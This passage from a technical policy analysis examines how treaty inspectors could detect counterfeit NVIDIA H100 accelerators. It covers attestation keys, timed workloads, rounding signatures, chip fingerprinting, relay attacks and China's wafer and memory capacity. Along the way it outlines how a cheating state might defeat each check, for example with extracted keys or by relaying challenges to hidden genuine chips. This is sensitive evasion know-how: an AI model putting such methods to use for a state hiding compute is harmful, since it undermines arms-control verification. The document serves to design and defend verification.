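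Checking a chip against NVIDIA's records wouldn't expose a replica if somebody had kept copies of the genuine private keys when NVIDIA wrote them into the fuses. A replica with one of those keys would match the records exactly, and the H100 the key was made for would show no damage. NVIDIA says it destroys the copies, but inspectors can't confirm that years later.

How far inspectors can trust a chip's identity also depends on the issuer's nationality. American inspectors in China can reasonably assume that NVIDIA isn't helping the Chinese government forge identities, but Chinese inspectors in an American data centre have less reason to assume that NVIDIA would refuse to help its own government. The position is reversed for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. If Huawei issued their keys, China could get as many valid identities as it wanted, and attestation would give American inspectors almost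 no evidence that a chip was genuine.

### What the H100's protections cover

NVIDIA designed these features for customers who rent accelerators in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data from the operator. The protected area is the whole package. The H100 encrypts data entering or leaving it, shuts off its debugging port, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. Inside the package, the arithmetic units work on unencrypted data, and the HBM is also unencrypted because NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical tools.

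Nertney's list of threats that the design should resist includes software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connection between server and accelerator. It explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is sensible for a cloud service, whose operator would risk losing customers by attacking the chips. Under a treaty, a state that might cheat owns the chips and can keep an H100 in a national laboratory for months.

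A valid signature also doesn't prove that an accelerator's memory is original or that its arithmetic units work. The permanent key is in the computing die, and the whitepaper doesn't mention any keys in the memory stacks, so an H100 whose HBM had been replaced would probably keep its identity. Before declaring its chips, a state could also fill some racks with failed H100s and hide the same number of working ones. If the security processors in the failed chips still ran, the chips would pass attestation under their own identities without any forgery, but a timed workload would expose them immediately.

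### The security record

Baker and colleagues consider a more ambitious use of the same features, which they call on-chip verification. The chips would sign records of the models they trained and the outputs they produced, for inspectors to check. They conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust", partly because such features have failed before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure boot. Apple and NVIDIA have also had failures in secure boot.

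Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies design and test these chips. The experts they interviewed favoured a separate section of the chip that handles only security, because a simple circuit is easier to protect. NVIDIA's GPUs instead rely on a processor with broader duties. Companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware, and NVIDIA had no programme that paid people for reporting flaws. Firmware updates can fix some weaknesses but not flaws in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

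Some hardware protections have held up better. People used to break the secure boot of iPhones routinely, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Baker and colleagues accept that existing on-chip mechanisms might be secure enough. A chip also has to do less to prove its identity than to keep a complete record of its work, so fewer things can go wrong, though both rely on the same private key.

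Three attacks published in 2025 broke protections of this kind in server processors, using physical access to the machine. WireTap defeated SGX, a protection feature in Intel's server processors, on machines with an older type of memory. Battering RAM, from a separate group, defeated it on the same generation of processors. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke the newest protections from both Intel and AMD. Its researchers say it also breaks the attestation of attached NVIDIA GPUs, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

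Both companies replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks that require physical access. Intel confirmed in its security notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the result doesn't change this position. A treaty therefore can't count on the manufacturers to close these gaps.

These results don't mean that anyone can now give a replica an H100's identity. In NVIDIA's system, a protected virtual machine on the server's processor checks the GPU for the customer. Someone who defeats the processor's protection can make the customer believe that a GPU passed when it didn't. Inspectors would avoid this by running the check on their own server. There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting the permanent private key from an H100, but an intelligence service that had done it would have no reason to publish it.

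### How much weight attestation can bear

Attestation is most useful against mass replication. A state could fake one H100 with a single stolen key, but 1,000 replicas would need 1,000 keys, each from a different chip. If a skilled team needed a week per chip, 20 teams would take about a year. Each extraction would also risk damaging an expensive chip and increase the number of people who might reveal the operation.

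Ansari (2026) offers some support for this view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He argues that treaty hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where tampering must leave evidence but needn't be impossible. He also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as counters that measure a chip's computation, are the least developed. Identity checks are further along, since the H100 already has them.

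The estimate of one week per chip is a guess and could be far too high. The first extraction might take years of research, but a state could then build specialized equipment and train technicians to use it. If each chip took an hour, one team could process 1,000 in about six months. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of security and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that existing features such as secure boot could support some kinds of verification. But they list protection against physical attacks by states among the open challenges.

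Cankaya goes further in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designing an inspection system on the assumption that signing keys, tamper-evident seals and similar protections can fail. They are never the only defence against counterfeits in this system, which relies heavily on guards, cameras and access controls, together with random inspections. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and invites corrections from specialists.

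Cankaya thinks neither side in an agreement between rivals is likely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments, or even from their own. He also doubts that anyone can prove a complex chip free of hidden weaknesses, partly because changes to the dopants are hard to see. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

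Cankaya points out that a state can secretly rehearse its attacks on a reconstruction of the inspectors' equipment. Rehearsing for attestation would be especially easy, because NVIDIA distributes the checking software to its customers. The state would know which replicas passed before an inspector arrived, and could hold back any that failed. But a state that wants to hide its cheating must avoid even a single discovery, which favours inspectors who use several independent checks.

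For a treaty with China, Cankaya's assumption is safer, because NVIDIA never claimed that the H100 would resist such an opponent. Attesting every declared chip is still worthwhile, because the check takes little effort and would catch any replica whose builders hadn't obtained a certified key. Chips that pass should still be physically inspected. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying chips by measurable quirks of their hardware instead, because someone with physical access might extract the keys.

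## Matching speed, power draw and numerical results

Once inspectors have connected a module to their own server, they can run workloads on it. To pass, a replica has to be as fast as an H100, draw no more power and produce the same numerical results. Speed is the hardest of these to fake, because engineers can always slow a chip down but can't use software to make it run faster than its circuits allow.

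### What inspectors can measure on a running chip

Benchmark programs measure how long a chip takes to do a known amount of work. NVIDIA's product page and architecture whitepaper give these peak values for the SXM version of the H100.

| Property | H100 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion operations per second | Multiply large matrices |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 989 trillion | Multiply large matrices |
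| 32-bit arithmetic | 67 trillion | Multiply and add long lists of numbers |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 34 trillion | Multiply and add long lists of numbers |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | Copy blocks too big for the caches |
| Level 1 cache | 256 KB in each multiprocessor | Time reads from larger and larger blocks |
| Level 2 cache | 50 MB, shared | Time reads from larger and larger blocks |
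| NVLink, the link to other accelerators | 900 GB per second | Exchange data with a genuine H100 |
| PCIe, the link to the server | 128 GB per second | Copy data to and from the server |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | Put a meter on the module's supply |

The product page lists twice these values for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, assuming the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Test data should therefore contain few zeros. Even the SXM module comes in more than one version. *Green500* (2026), a paper on measuring the energy efficiency of the Kuma cluster, describes some with 94 GB of memory instead of the usual 80.

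Caches are small, fast memories on the die that hold recently used data. A program can find their sizes by reading from larger and larger blocks of memory, because reads suddenly take longer when a block no longer fits in a cache. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) gives delays for the A100, the H100's predecessor, of about 4 clock cycles for data in a register, 30 for memory inside the same multiprocessor and 250 to 500 for main memory. A replica with different cache sizes would show the jumps in read time at the wrong block sizes.

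Programs usually time single memory reads with the chip's own cycle counter, which can't be trusted if the state built the chip. Inspectors can instead use their own clock to time a long chain of reads, in which each read supplies the address of the next so that the chip can't overlap them. If one read takes 140 nanoseconds, a chain of 100 million takes 14 seconds.

The same caution applies to power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) lists 24 H100 modules whose power limit NVIDIA's management software reports as 700 watts, but a replica could report any figure its builders chose. The Kuma team measured power at the racks' distribution units, which works for a whole cluster. To judge one module, inspectors would need a meter on its own supply.

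Even an accurate power meter would catch only some replicas. A shell could contain a heating element that draws 700 watts and warms the heat sink convincingly. Power is more informative when inspectors measure it during a speed test, because a replica can draw extra power but can't use less than its chip needs to do the work. The Kuma team also ran its H100s with the power limit set to 350, 500 and 700 watts. Inspectors could do the same and compare the speed at each setting with that of a genuine H100. A copy made on SMIC's less efficient process would probably be slower at all three.

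### A stand-in built on the Ascend 950DT

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is the obvious domestic chip to base a replica on. Epoch AI puts its speed at 1 petaFLOP (a thousand trillion operations per second) at 8-bit precision, about half that of an H100. Its memory runs at 4 TB per second, slightly faster than the H100's, but firmware could slow it to match.

The stand-in would therefore pass a test of memory bandwidth but fail one of matrix arithmetic. It might do even worse on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely uses. If Huawei left out hardware for it, software would have to build each operation from many smaller ones. The stand-in would also need a link that genuine H100s accept as NVLink. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of GPUs in Meta's data centres, found that large transfers between H200s in one server took nearly the same time on every run, so inspectors could set a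 narrow tolerance when testing the link's speed.

Adding silicon could close the gap in arithmetic speed. The 950DT has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so it uses roughly the H100's total die area to reach half its speed. Matching the H100 with the same design would take four of these dies, or two close to the reticle limit. An X-ray would show either arrangement, and the module would need about twice the 950DT's power.

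Timing could also reveal a stand-in's extra dies, but that evidence is easy to misread. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each multiprocessor took to read from different regions of memory on five rented GPUs. On NVIDIA's B200, which has two computing dies, a read that crossed between the dies took 308 cycles instead of 278, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds. The penalty was almost the same, 31 cycles, on the H200, which has a single die with its level 2 cache split in two. The H100 reportedly uses the same die as the H200, so an inspector who treated this penalty as proof of a second die would probably fail genuine H100s. Timing could still expose the stand-in if the link between its dies were slower than the H100's internal one.

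Raising the power limit would help much less than adding silicon. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, doubling the clock takes eight times the power. Even NVIDIA's own chips gain little speed from extra power near the top of their range. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) puts each GPU in NVIDIA's later GB200 system at 2.4 times an H100's performance with a 960-watt limit and 2.5 times with what appears to be the full 1,200 watts, so raising the limit by 25 percent adds only about 4 percent more speed.

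The easiest way for a replica to match a faster chip's speed would be to calculate less precisely. The 950DT has the same computing die as the 950PR, which reaches 2 petaFLOPs on 4-bit numbers, so the 950DT could match an H100's 8-bit speed by doing the work in 4-bit. Inspectors who only timed the work would miss this, so they also have to check that the results match to the last bit.

### Rounding signatures

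Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the sum to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

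An accelerator adds thousands of products to calculate one element of a matrix. It adds them in parallel, in groups whose size depends on the circuit. In the A100's matrix units, for example, each step adds eight 16-bit products to a running total, and one instruction chains two such steps. Software then sets the order in which the partial sums are combined. Together, the hardware and software produce a pattern in the last bits of the result, which people often mistake for random noise if they don't know its source.

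*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that variation in GPU inference results is mostly not random. Language models run on rented NVIDIA GPUs produced identical bits every time, as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies, one a plug-in card and the other an SXM module, matched exactly. Results varied between runs only in a few routines for integer-compressed models, in which threads add to a shared total in no fixed order. Changing the version of NVIDIA's software libraries could shift intermediate values by 1 to 5 percent.

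He then wrote a program that reproduces these results on a CPU. It imitates the order of the sums, the width of the window in which the chip lines up numbers before adding them, and the errors in the circuits for functions such as exponentials. He measured those errors by running the chip on every possible 32-bit input and storing the answers. For one type of block in a small language model, the program matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values he compared. He tested only NVIDIA chips, running models that were answering prompts, not being trained.

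Cankaya wants to use these patterns to check which hardware and software produced a given output. But he reproduced an H100's exact bits with a program on a server processor, and a program inside a replica could do the same. Correct bits show that the inspected state knows how an H100 rounds, which anyone can now learn from a published emulator. They are weak evidence of which chip produced them unless they also arrive as fast as an H100 would produce them.

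Imitating another chip's arithmetic is very slow. Cankaya considers a server processor that peaks at about 27 trillion operations per second. He assumes that it sustains 60 percent of this and that imitation slows it by at least another factor of ten, which leaves about 1.6 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 running at 80 percent of its 16-bit peak does nearly 800 trillion, so the processor would need about eight hours to do one minute of its work. A stand-in based on an Ascend chip would be faster, but it couldn't use its matrix units in the normal way if they group sums differently from an H100's. Its speed on a test that requires exactly matching results could fall far below half an H100's.

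Checking how a chip rounds its results can't expose a replica that shares NVIDIA's arithmetic circuits, because an accurate copy would round as the original does, whichever factory made it. A relabelled H20 probably would too.

### A 60-second challenge

Inspectors could combine the two checks in a workload that takes a genuine H100 one minute.

1. The inspectors install the module in their own server, with good cooling, and disconnect it from everything else.
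2. They send it a random seed, from which it generates its input, so the state can't prepare answers in advance.
3. The module multiplies pairs of matrices of 50,000 by 50,000 numbers in 8-bit arithmetic, 380 times. Each multiplication uses the result of the one before.
4. It returns a hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the result changes, and the inspectors stop the clock.
5. They compare the hash with the one from a trusted H100 that ran the same software on the same seed.

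Multiplying two such matrices takes 2 × 50,000³, or 2.5 × 10^14, operations, and the whole challenge takes 9.5 × 10^16. Assuming an H100 sustains 80 percent of its peak speed, it finishes in 60 seconds. A 950DT with the same efficiency would need 119 seconds, even if producing the right bits took no extra time.

The deadline has to allow for differences between genuine chips. Golden and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the H200. GPUs of the same model differed by 1.6 to 14 percent, depending on the model and the data centre, and repeated runs on a single GPU varied by 1 to 6.5 percent. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), which covers five supercomputers with older chips, reports an average variation of 8 percent, with outliers that took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

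| Module | Throughput | Time for the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical genuine H100 | 100% | 60 seconds |
| Genuine H100 at the edge of the 14 percent spread | 88% | 68 seconds |
| Copy on SMIC's N+3 with every unit, 13 percent slower | 87% | 69 seconds |
| Genuine chip as slow as the worst outliers of 2022 | 67% | 90 seconds |
| N+3 copy cut down to the H100's die area | 61% | 98 seconds |
| Stand-in based on the Ascend 950DT | 51% | 119 seconds |
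| H20 relabelled as an H100 | 15% | 400 seconds |

A deadline of 90 seconds would catch the last three and pass nearly every genuine chip. The full copy, at 69 seconds, is harder to catch because it looks just like a slow but genuine H100. Repeating the test wouldn't tell them apart, because slow GPUs tend to stay slow, according to *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work in GPU clusters.

Better test conditions would make the full copy easier to detect. Much of the variation comes from clock speed, and Golden and colleagues attribute 76 percent of the clock changes they recorded to limits that software imposes when a chip gets hot. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that on three clusters at a computing centre in Erlangen, repeated runs on one component stayed within 1 percent and identical components differed by up to 5 percent. If inspectors achieved that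 spread with their own cooling, every genuine H100 would finish within about 63 seconds, and the full copy would miss the deadline by 6 seconds.

Inspectors should time chips at full clock speed, even though a lower clock gives steadier timings, because the copy's weakness is that it can't run that fast. They also shouldn't judge individual chips from how fast a whole cluster trains a model. NVIDIA says it routinely sees gaps of 8 to 12 percent between its partners' clusters and its own reference design, even with identical hardware and the same workload.

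Large numbers of modules would help the inspectors too. A single module that took 69 seconds would prove nothing, but ordinary variation would not explain a tenth of a data centre's modules clustering around 69 seconds while the rest clustered around 60.

Timing can be much more precise on a single chip. Ivanov and colleagues designed a checksum that keeps an A100 at 99 percent of its peak speed for about half a second. Over 100 runs, its duration had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds, or 0.2 percent. When they added one useless instruction to a loop of 428, even the fastest run exceeded their time limit. The test was meant to detect altered software on a GPU already accepted as genuine, so it shows how precise a timed test can be but not how much the timing varies between genuine chips.

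### Recognising individual chips

Differences between genuine chips complicate a speed test, but they might also identify a chip. Tee and Happel tried this on 24 H200s rented from a cloud service. All of a chip's multiprocessors repeatedly try to add one to a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect which ones get there first, and the record of that order is the chip's fingerprint. A seed selects which threads take part and how long each waits, so inspectors can ask for a new fingerprint every time.

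They ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all, each lasting about 2.9 seconds. Of every ten runs, eight served as the reference and two as the test. Matching a single test run to the most similar reference identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised the accuracy to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval that goes down to 98.5 percent.

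That is impressive for a first attempt, but the test was small. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, there are far more chances for two fingerprints to look alike. Tee and Happel didn't test whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport or changes in temperature, and they didn't try to imitate a chip. They list imitation as future work, along with finding out whether a state could simulate a GPU fast enough to answer in its place. Alpay and Alpay used memory timings to separate two GPUs perfectly, but the GPUs were different products, and they say this doesn't show that the method can distinguish chips of the same model.

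For a treaty, the larger problem is that somebody has to record each chip's reference fingerprint while the chip is certainly genuine. Tee and Happel suggest doing this before sale, which is no longer possible for the H100s already in China. If a state swapped its chips before the first inspection, the inspectors would record the replicas' fingerprints and then confirm at every visit that the same replicas were still there. Fingerprinting could still prevent later swaps.

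### Passing the work to a genuine chip

A replica that can reach a genuine H100 elsewhere can forward the seed to it, have it run the challenge, and return the right hash on time. The protocol from Ivanov and colleagues rules this out only by assuming that an attacker doesn't bring a more powerful machine into the network, but an inspected state with hidden H100s has such machines.

Fingerprints don't help if the state lets inspectors record its genuine H100s, then replaces them with replicas and uses the originals as proxies. Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing map defeats relays because a proxy can't reproduce the map of the chip that inspectors recorded. That works if the proxy is a different chip, but here it is the recorded chip.

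The delay from a relay is even harder to detect here than in identity checks, because a few milliseconds are too small to notice in a challenge that lasts a minute. Inspectors could increase the delay by splitting the challenge into 100,000 steps and sending a fresh random number before each one. A relay to a chip 10 km away, which takes 0.1 milliseconds per round trip, would then add 10 seconds. A relay to a chip 1 km away would add only one second, which is well within normal variation.

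The helper might be much closer than that. In a data centre with 9,000 genuine H100s and 1,000 replicas, each replica has thousands of genuine chips within a few hundred metres. Testing every module at once wouldn't expose the replicas if the operator could spread the work evenly across the genuine chips. The 9,000 would finish all 10,000 challenges in about 67 seconds, which is inside the 14 percent spread.

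Disconnecting a module and testing it in a shielded enclosure solves the problem for that module. For modules that stay in their racks, inspectors need some control over the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway where a data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway records a hash of all traffic, so that inspectors can later demand the original data and check that it belongs to declared work. It also overwrites the parts of network messages where someone could hide information, and evens out the messages' timing. An optical splitter lets both sides see the hashes as they leave, so neither has to trust the other's electronics.

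The gateway would make it hard to send large amounts of work to a hidden site, but a timed challenge requires sending only a seed and a hash of a few dozen bytes each. Cankaya and colleagues don't restrict hidden messages in users' incoming requests, so an outside accomplice could send in the answer disguised as a question to a chatbot. Getting the seed out would be harder, though perhaps not impossible for so few bytes. Inspectors could prevent this by filling the module's memory with 80 GB of random data and making the challenge use all of it. The replica would then have to send all 80 GB to its helper, which would take almost 11 minutes over a hidden connection of 1 gigabit per second.

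The gateway also doesn't monitor traffic that stays inside the building, where the nearest helpers are. Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on taps for the internal network. They rely on physical monitoring to detect secret transmitters, and Cankaya's wider inspection system includes radio and acoustic sensors for that purpose. Until such equipment exists, a passed challenge is good evidence only for a module that the inspectors disconnected themselves.

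## What SMIC's and Huawei's output shows about volume

A state would need thousands of replicas to hide a useful amount of computing power, even if each one passed every test. Nobody outside China knows how many H100-sized dies SMIC could make if the government asked for them. The closest evidence is the output of Huawei's Ascend line, the accelerators that China has tried hardest to make at home.

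### What Huawei has shipped, and who made the parts

The Ascend 910B has one large computing die. Its successor, the 910C, has two of these dies in one package and 128 GB of memory instead of 64. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 total at 800,000.

These figures overstate what China could have done alone. Engineers who took apart a 910C found memory from South Korea and computing dies from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

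If every Ascend shipped in 2024 was a 910B, the two years' shipments contained about 2 million computing dies. If a quarter of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million, and Patel and colleagues think it got more than 2.9 million from TSMC. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a lower figure from CSIS of more than 2 million. If that figure is right, SMIC would have had to make up to 600,000. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the shipment totals are weak evidence of how many.

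The Ascend 950 is better evidence, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more heavily on SMIC for it. In early 2026, Huawei began volume production of the 950PR, the version with slower memory. The 950DT, which needs HBM, followed later in the year. Both use two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C.

### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

SMIC's denser process accounts for part of the change. If Huawei had simply redrawn the 910C's die for N+3, the die would have measured about 545 square millimetres. Yield probably accounts for the rest.

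To show the effect of die size, Epoch AI starts from a phone processor, the Kirin 9020, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, SMIC's process leaves about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work. The 70 percent is an assumption, but it fits the range of 0.2 to 0.3 defects that seemed likely for N+3. The same formula gives these results for one 300 mm wafer:

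| Die | Area (square mm) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| H100-sized replica | 814 | 63 | 12% | 7 or 8 |

A pair of Ascend 950 dies has almost the same total area as one H100 die, but a wafer would provide 25 good pairs and only seven or eight good H100-sized dies. The advantage is smaller at a lower defect rate. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by the 40 percent yield the Financial Times reported for the 910C, a wafer would provide about 41 good pairs or 20 good H100-sized dies.

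A replica builder can't split the die into smaller ones, because an X-ray would reveal the split. But a replica die with enough spare units to repair defects in half its area would yield about 35 percent instead of 12.

Huawei's choice suggests that large dies on N+3 are expensive, not that SMIC can't make them. Huawei also paid for the smaller dies in speed. The 950 is worth half an H100, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 for the 910C. (It compares the 950 on 8-bit arithmetic and the 910C on 16-bit, since the older chip doesn't support the 8-bit format.)

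### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, made up of 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for NVIDIA's output. Huawei's total would be under 4 percent of NVIDIA's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimates' uncertainty ranges.

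The market research firm IDC independently counted 572,000 accelerators shipped by Huawei in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. It seems to have made a similar jump in 2025, from roughly 300,000 in the first half to about 500,000 in the second, so Epoch AI's estimate is plausible.

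More recent news makes Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 look a little high. Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and in September it acknowledged that it couldn't meet domestic demand (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*). By early December, some customers who had ordered the 950DT in the previous two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027 (UDN, *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*). Huawei was still testing the large systems that link many 950DTs together and expected to supply them in volume around the turn of the year. The AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

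The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has also moved the Ascend 960DT's launch from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Tom's Hardware gives the 960DT's expected speed as 2 petaFLOPs at 8-bit precision. That would make it the first Ascend to match the H100's peak on this measure, five years after that chip's launch.

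Releasing the 960DT earlier may not increase Huawei's total output. Epoch AI, writing when Huawei still planned the chip for late 2027, expected SMIC to make it on N+3, so Huawei would have to get the extra speed mostly by using more silicon. The 960DT also has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, but is only twice as fast. If memory limits Huawei's output, switching from the smaller 950DT to the 960DT would reduce the total rated performance it gets from the same memory supply by about a third.

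### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of three or more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues published a forecast that they called conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure for actual output, summarised in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The CSIS report that Zafar describes gives a target, attributed to industry sources.

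| Source | Quantity | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, according to Zafar | SMIC's target for 7 nm by the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Forecast of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, according to Reuters | China's output of relatively advanced chips in early 2026 | Under 20,000 |
| Nikkei, according to Reuters | China's goal for one to two years later | 100,000 |

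The Reuters summary gives Nikkei's figures without specifying that they are monthly, but MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) describes the 100,000 target as monthly. Annual figures would also make little sense, because at the yield in the earlier table, 20,000 wafers a year would provide only about 6 million phone processors, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

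The main reason for the gap is probably that Patel and colleagues forecast capacity and Nikkei reported output. A new production line takes months to reach the rate its machines allow, and engineers use some wafers for trials. Moving machines from N+2 to N+3 also reduces the number of wafers a fab finishes each month, because N+3 needs more exposures per wafer. Idle machines explain less of the gap, since SMIC used 97.3 percent of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That figure covers the whole company, though, and most of its production uses older processes.

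Adding up the likely demand, using the yields in the earlier table, gives a rough idea of which estimate is closer. The 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 4,400 wafers a month, and 30 million phone processors a year would need about 8,000. If SMIC made every die for the 2026 910Cs, they would need about 6,000 more. The four largest Chinese accelerator designers after Huawei shipped about 380,000 units in the first half of the year, which would add only about 9,000 even if each unit contained as much silicon as a 910C and SMIC made them all. The total is under 30,000 wafers a month.

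A capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would therefore have left half of SMIC's advanced lines idle, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Liang and Li (2026) wrote in July, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, that limited capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. For 2026, 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month seems the best guess.

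This would change quickly if China met its own targets. Nikkei's sources also mentioned a goal of adding 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) repeats Nikkei's caution that US controls on equipment make the expansion uncertain. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until mid or late 2028.

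SMIC is also losing its monopoly on the process. Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* reported in March 2026 that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chip maker, was preparing a 7 nm line at its Fab 6 in Shanghai with Huawei's help. Hua Hong planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, and the Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line for a trial chip. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong has probably adopted SMIC's process, which is consistent with STEEL's report that SMIC is licensing it.

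Making 1,000 H100-sized dies would take only about 130 wafers at a 12 percent yield, and even a few thousand wafers a month would barely affect China's total output. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs several fabs of its own, so inspectors who monitored only SMIC could miss a replica project.

### A budget for 100,000 replicas

The number of wafers a state would need to make 100,000 replicas, each with a die the size of the H100's, would depend on the yield. The table compares that number with one month's production at the low and high estimates for 2026.

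| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers needed | Share of a month at 20,000 wafers | Share of a month at 60,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 28 | 3,600 | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 12 | 8,100 | 41% | 14% |
| 9% | 5 or 6 | 18,000 | 90% | 30% |

At the 12 percent yield in Epoch AI's example, the state would need about 13,000 wafers. If a quarter of the packages failed in assembly, it would need a third more wafers in every case. The worst case in the table would then require 24,000 wafers, or 2,000 a month for a year. China could supply these wafers, though SMIC's customers would wait longer for theirs.

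Memory is the tighter limit. The 100,000 replicas would contain 500,000 stacks of HBM, about half the domestic stacks that Epoch AI expects to go into finished Ascends in 2026. The computing dies would take 1.5 to 7.5 percent of China's advanced wafers that year, even if SMIC made only 20,000 a month. Patel and colleagues also think memory, not SMIC, limits Huawei. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, instead of about 300,000.

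Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, more than three times its projected level at the end of 2026. If SMIC's output grows more slowly than that, its wafers would replace HBM as the limit. Nobody has published how many of SMIC's advanced wafers are N+3 and how many are N+2, so a state that insisted on N+3, the denser process, might run out of wafers sooner than these totals suggest.

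The limits on wafers and memory matter only once the state has a design. Copying a chip would first take four or five years of reverse engineering and redesign, which a bigger budget for wafers or memory wouldn't shorten. The exercise also assumes that China has 100,000 H100s to hide. US rules have kept NVIDIA from selling the H100 there, so a Chinese register would probably list more H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, than H100s. An H800 replica would need much the same silicon and memory as an H100 replica.

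Outsiders would have little chance of noticing the missing wafers. The estimates for 2026 differ by 40,000 wafers a month, and the whole project would need less than half that many in total at a 9 percent yield, before packaging losses. Shipment counts aren't precise enough either. IDC counted about 2 million accelerators in China in half a year, so parts for 100,000 replicas made over a year would equal roughly 2.5 percent of a year's shipments at that rate.

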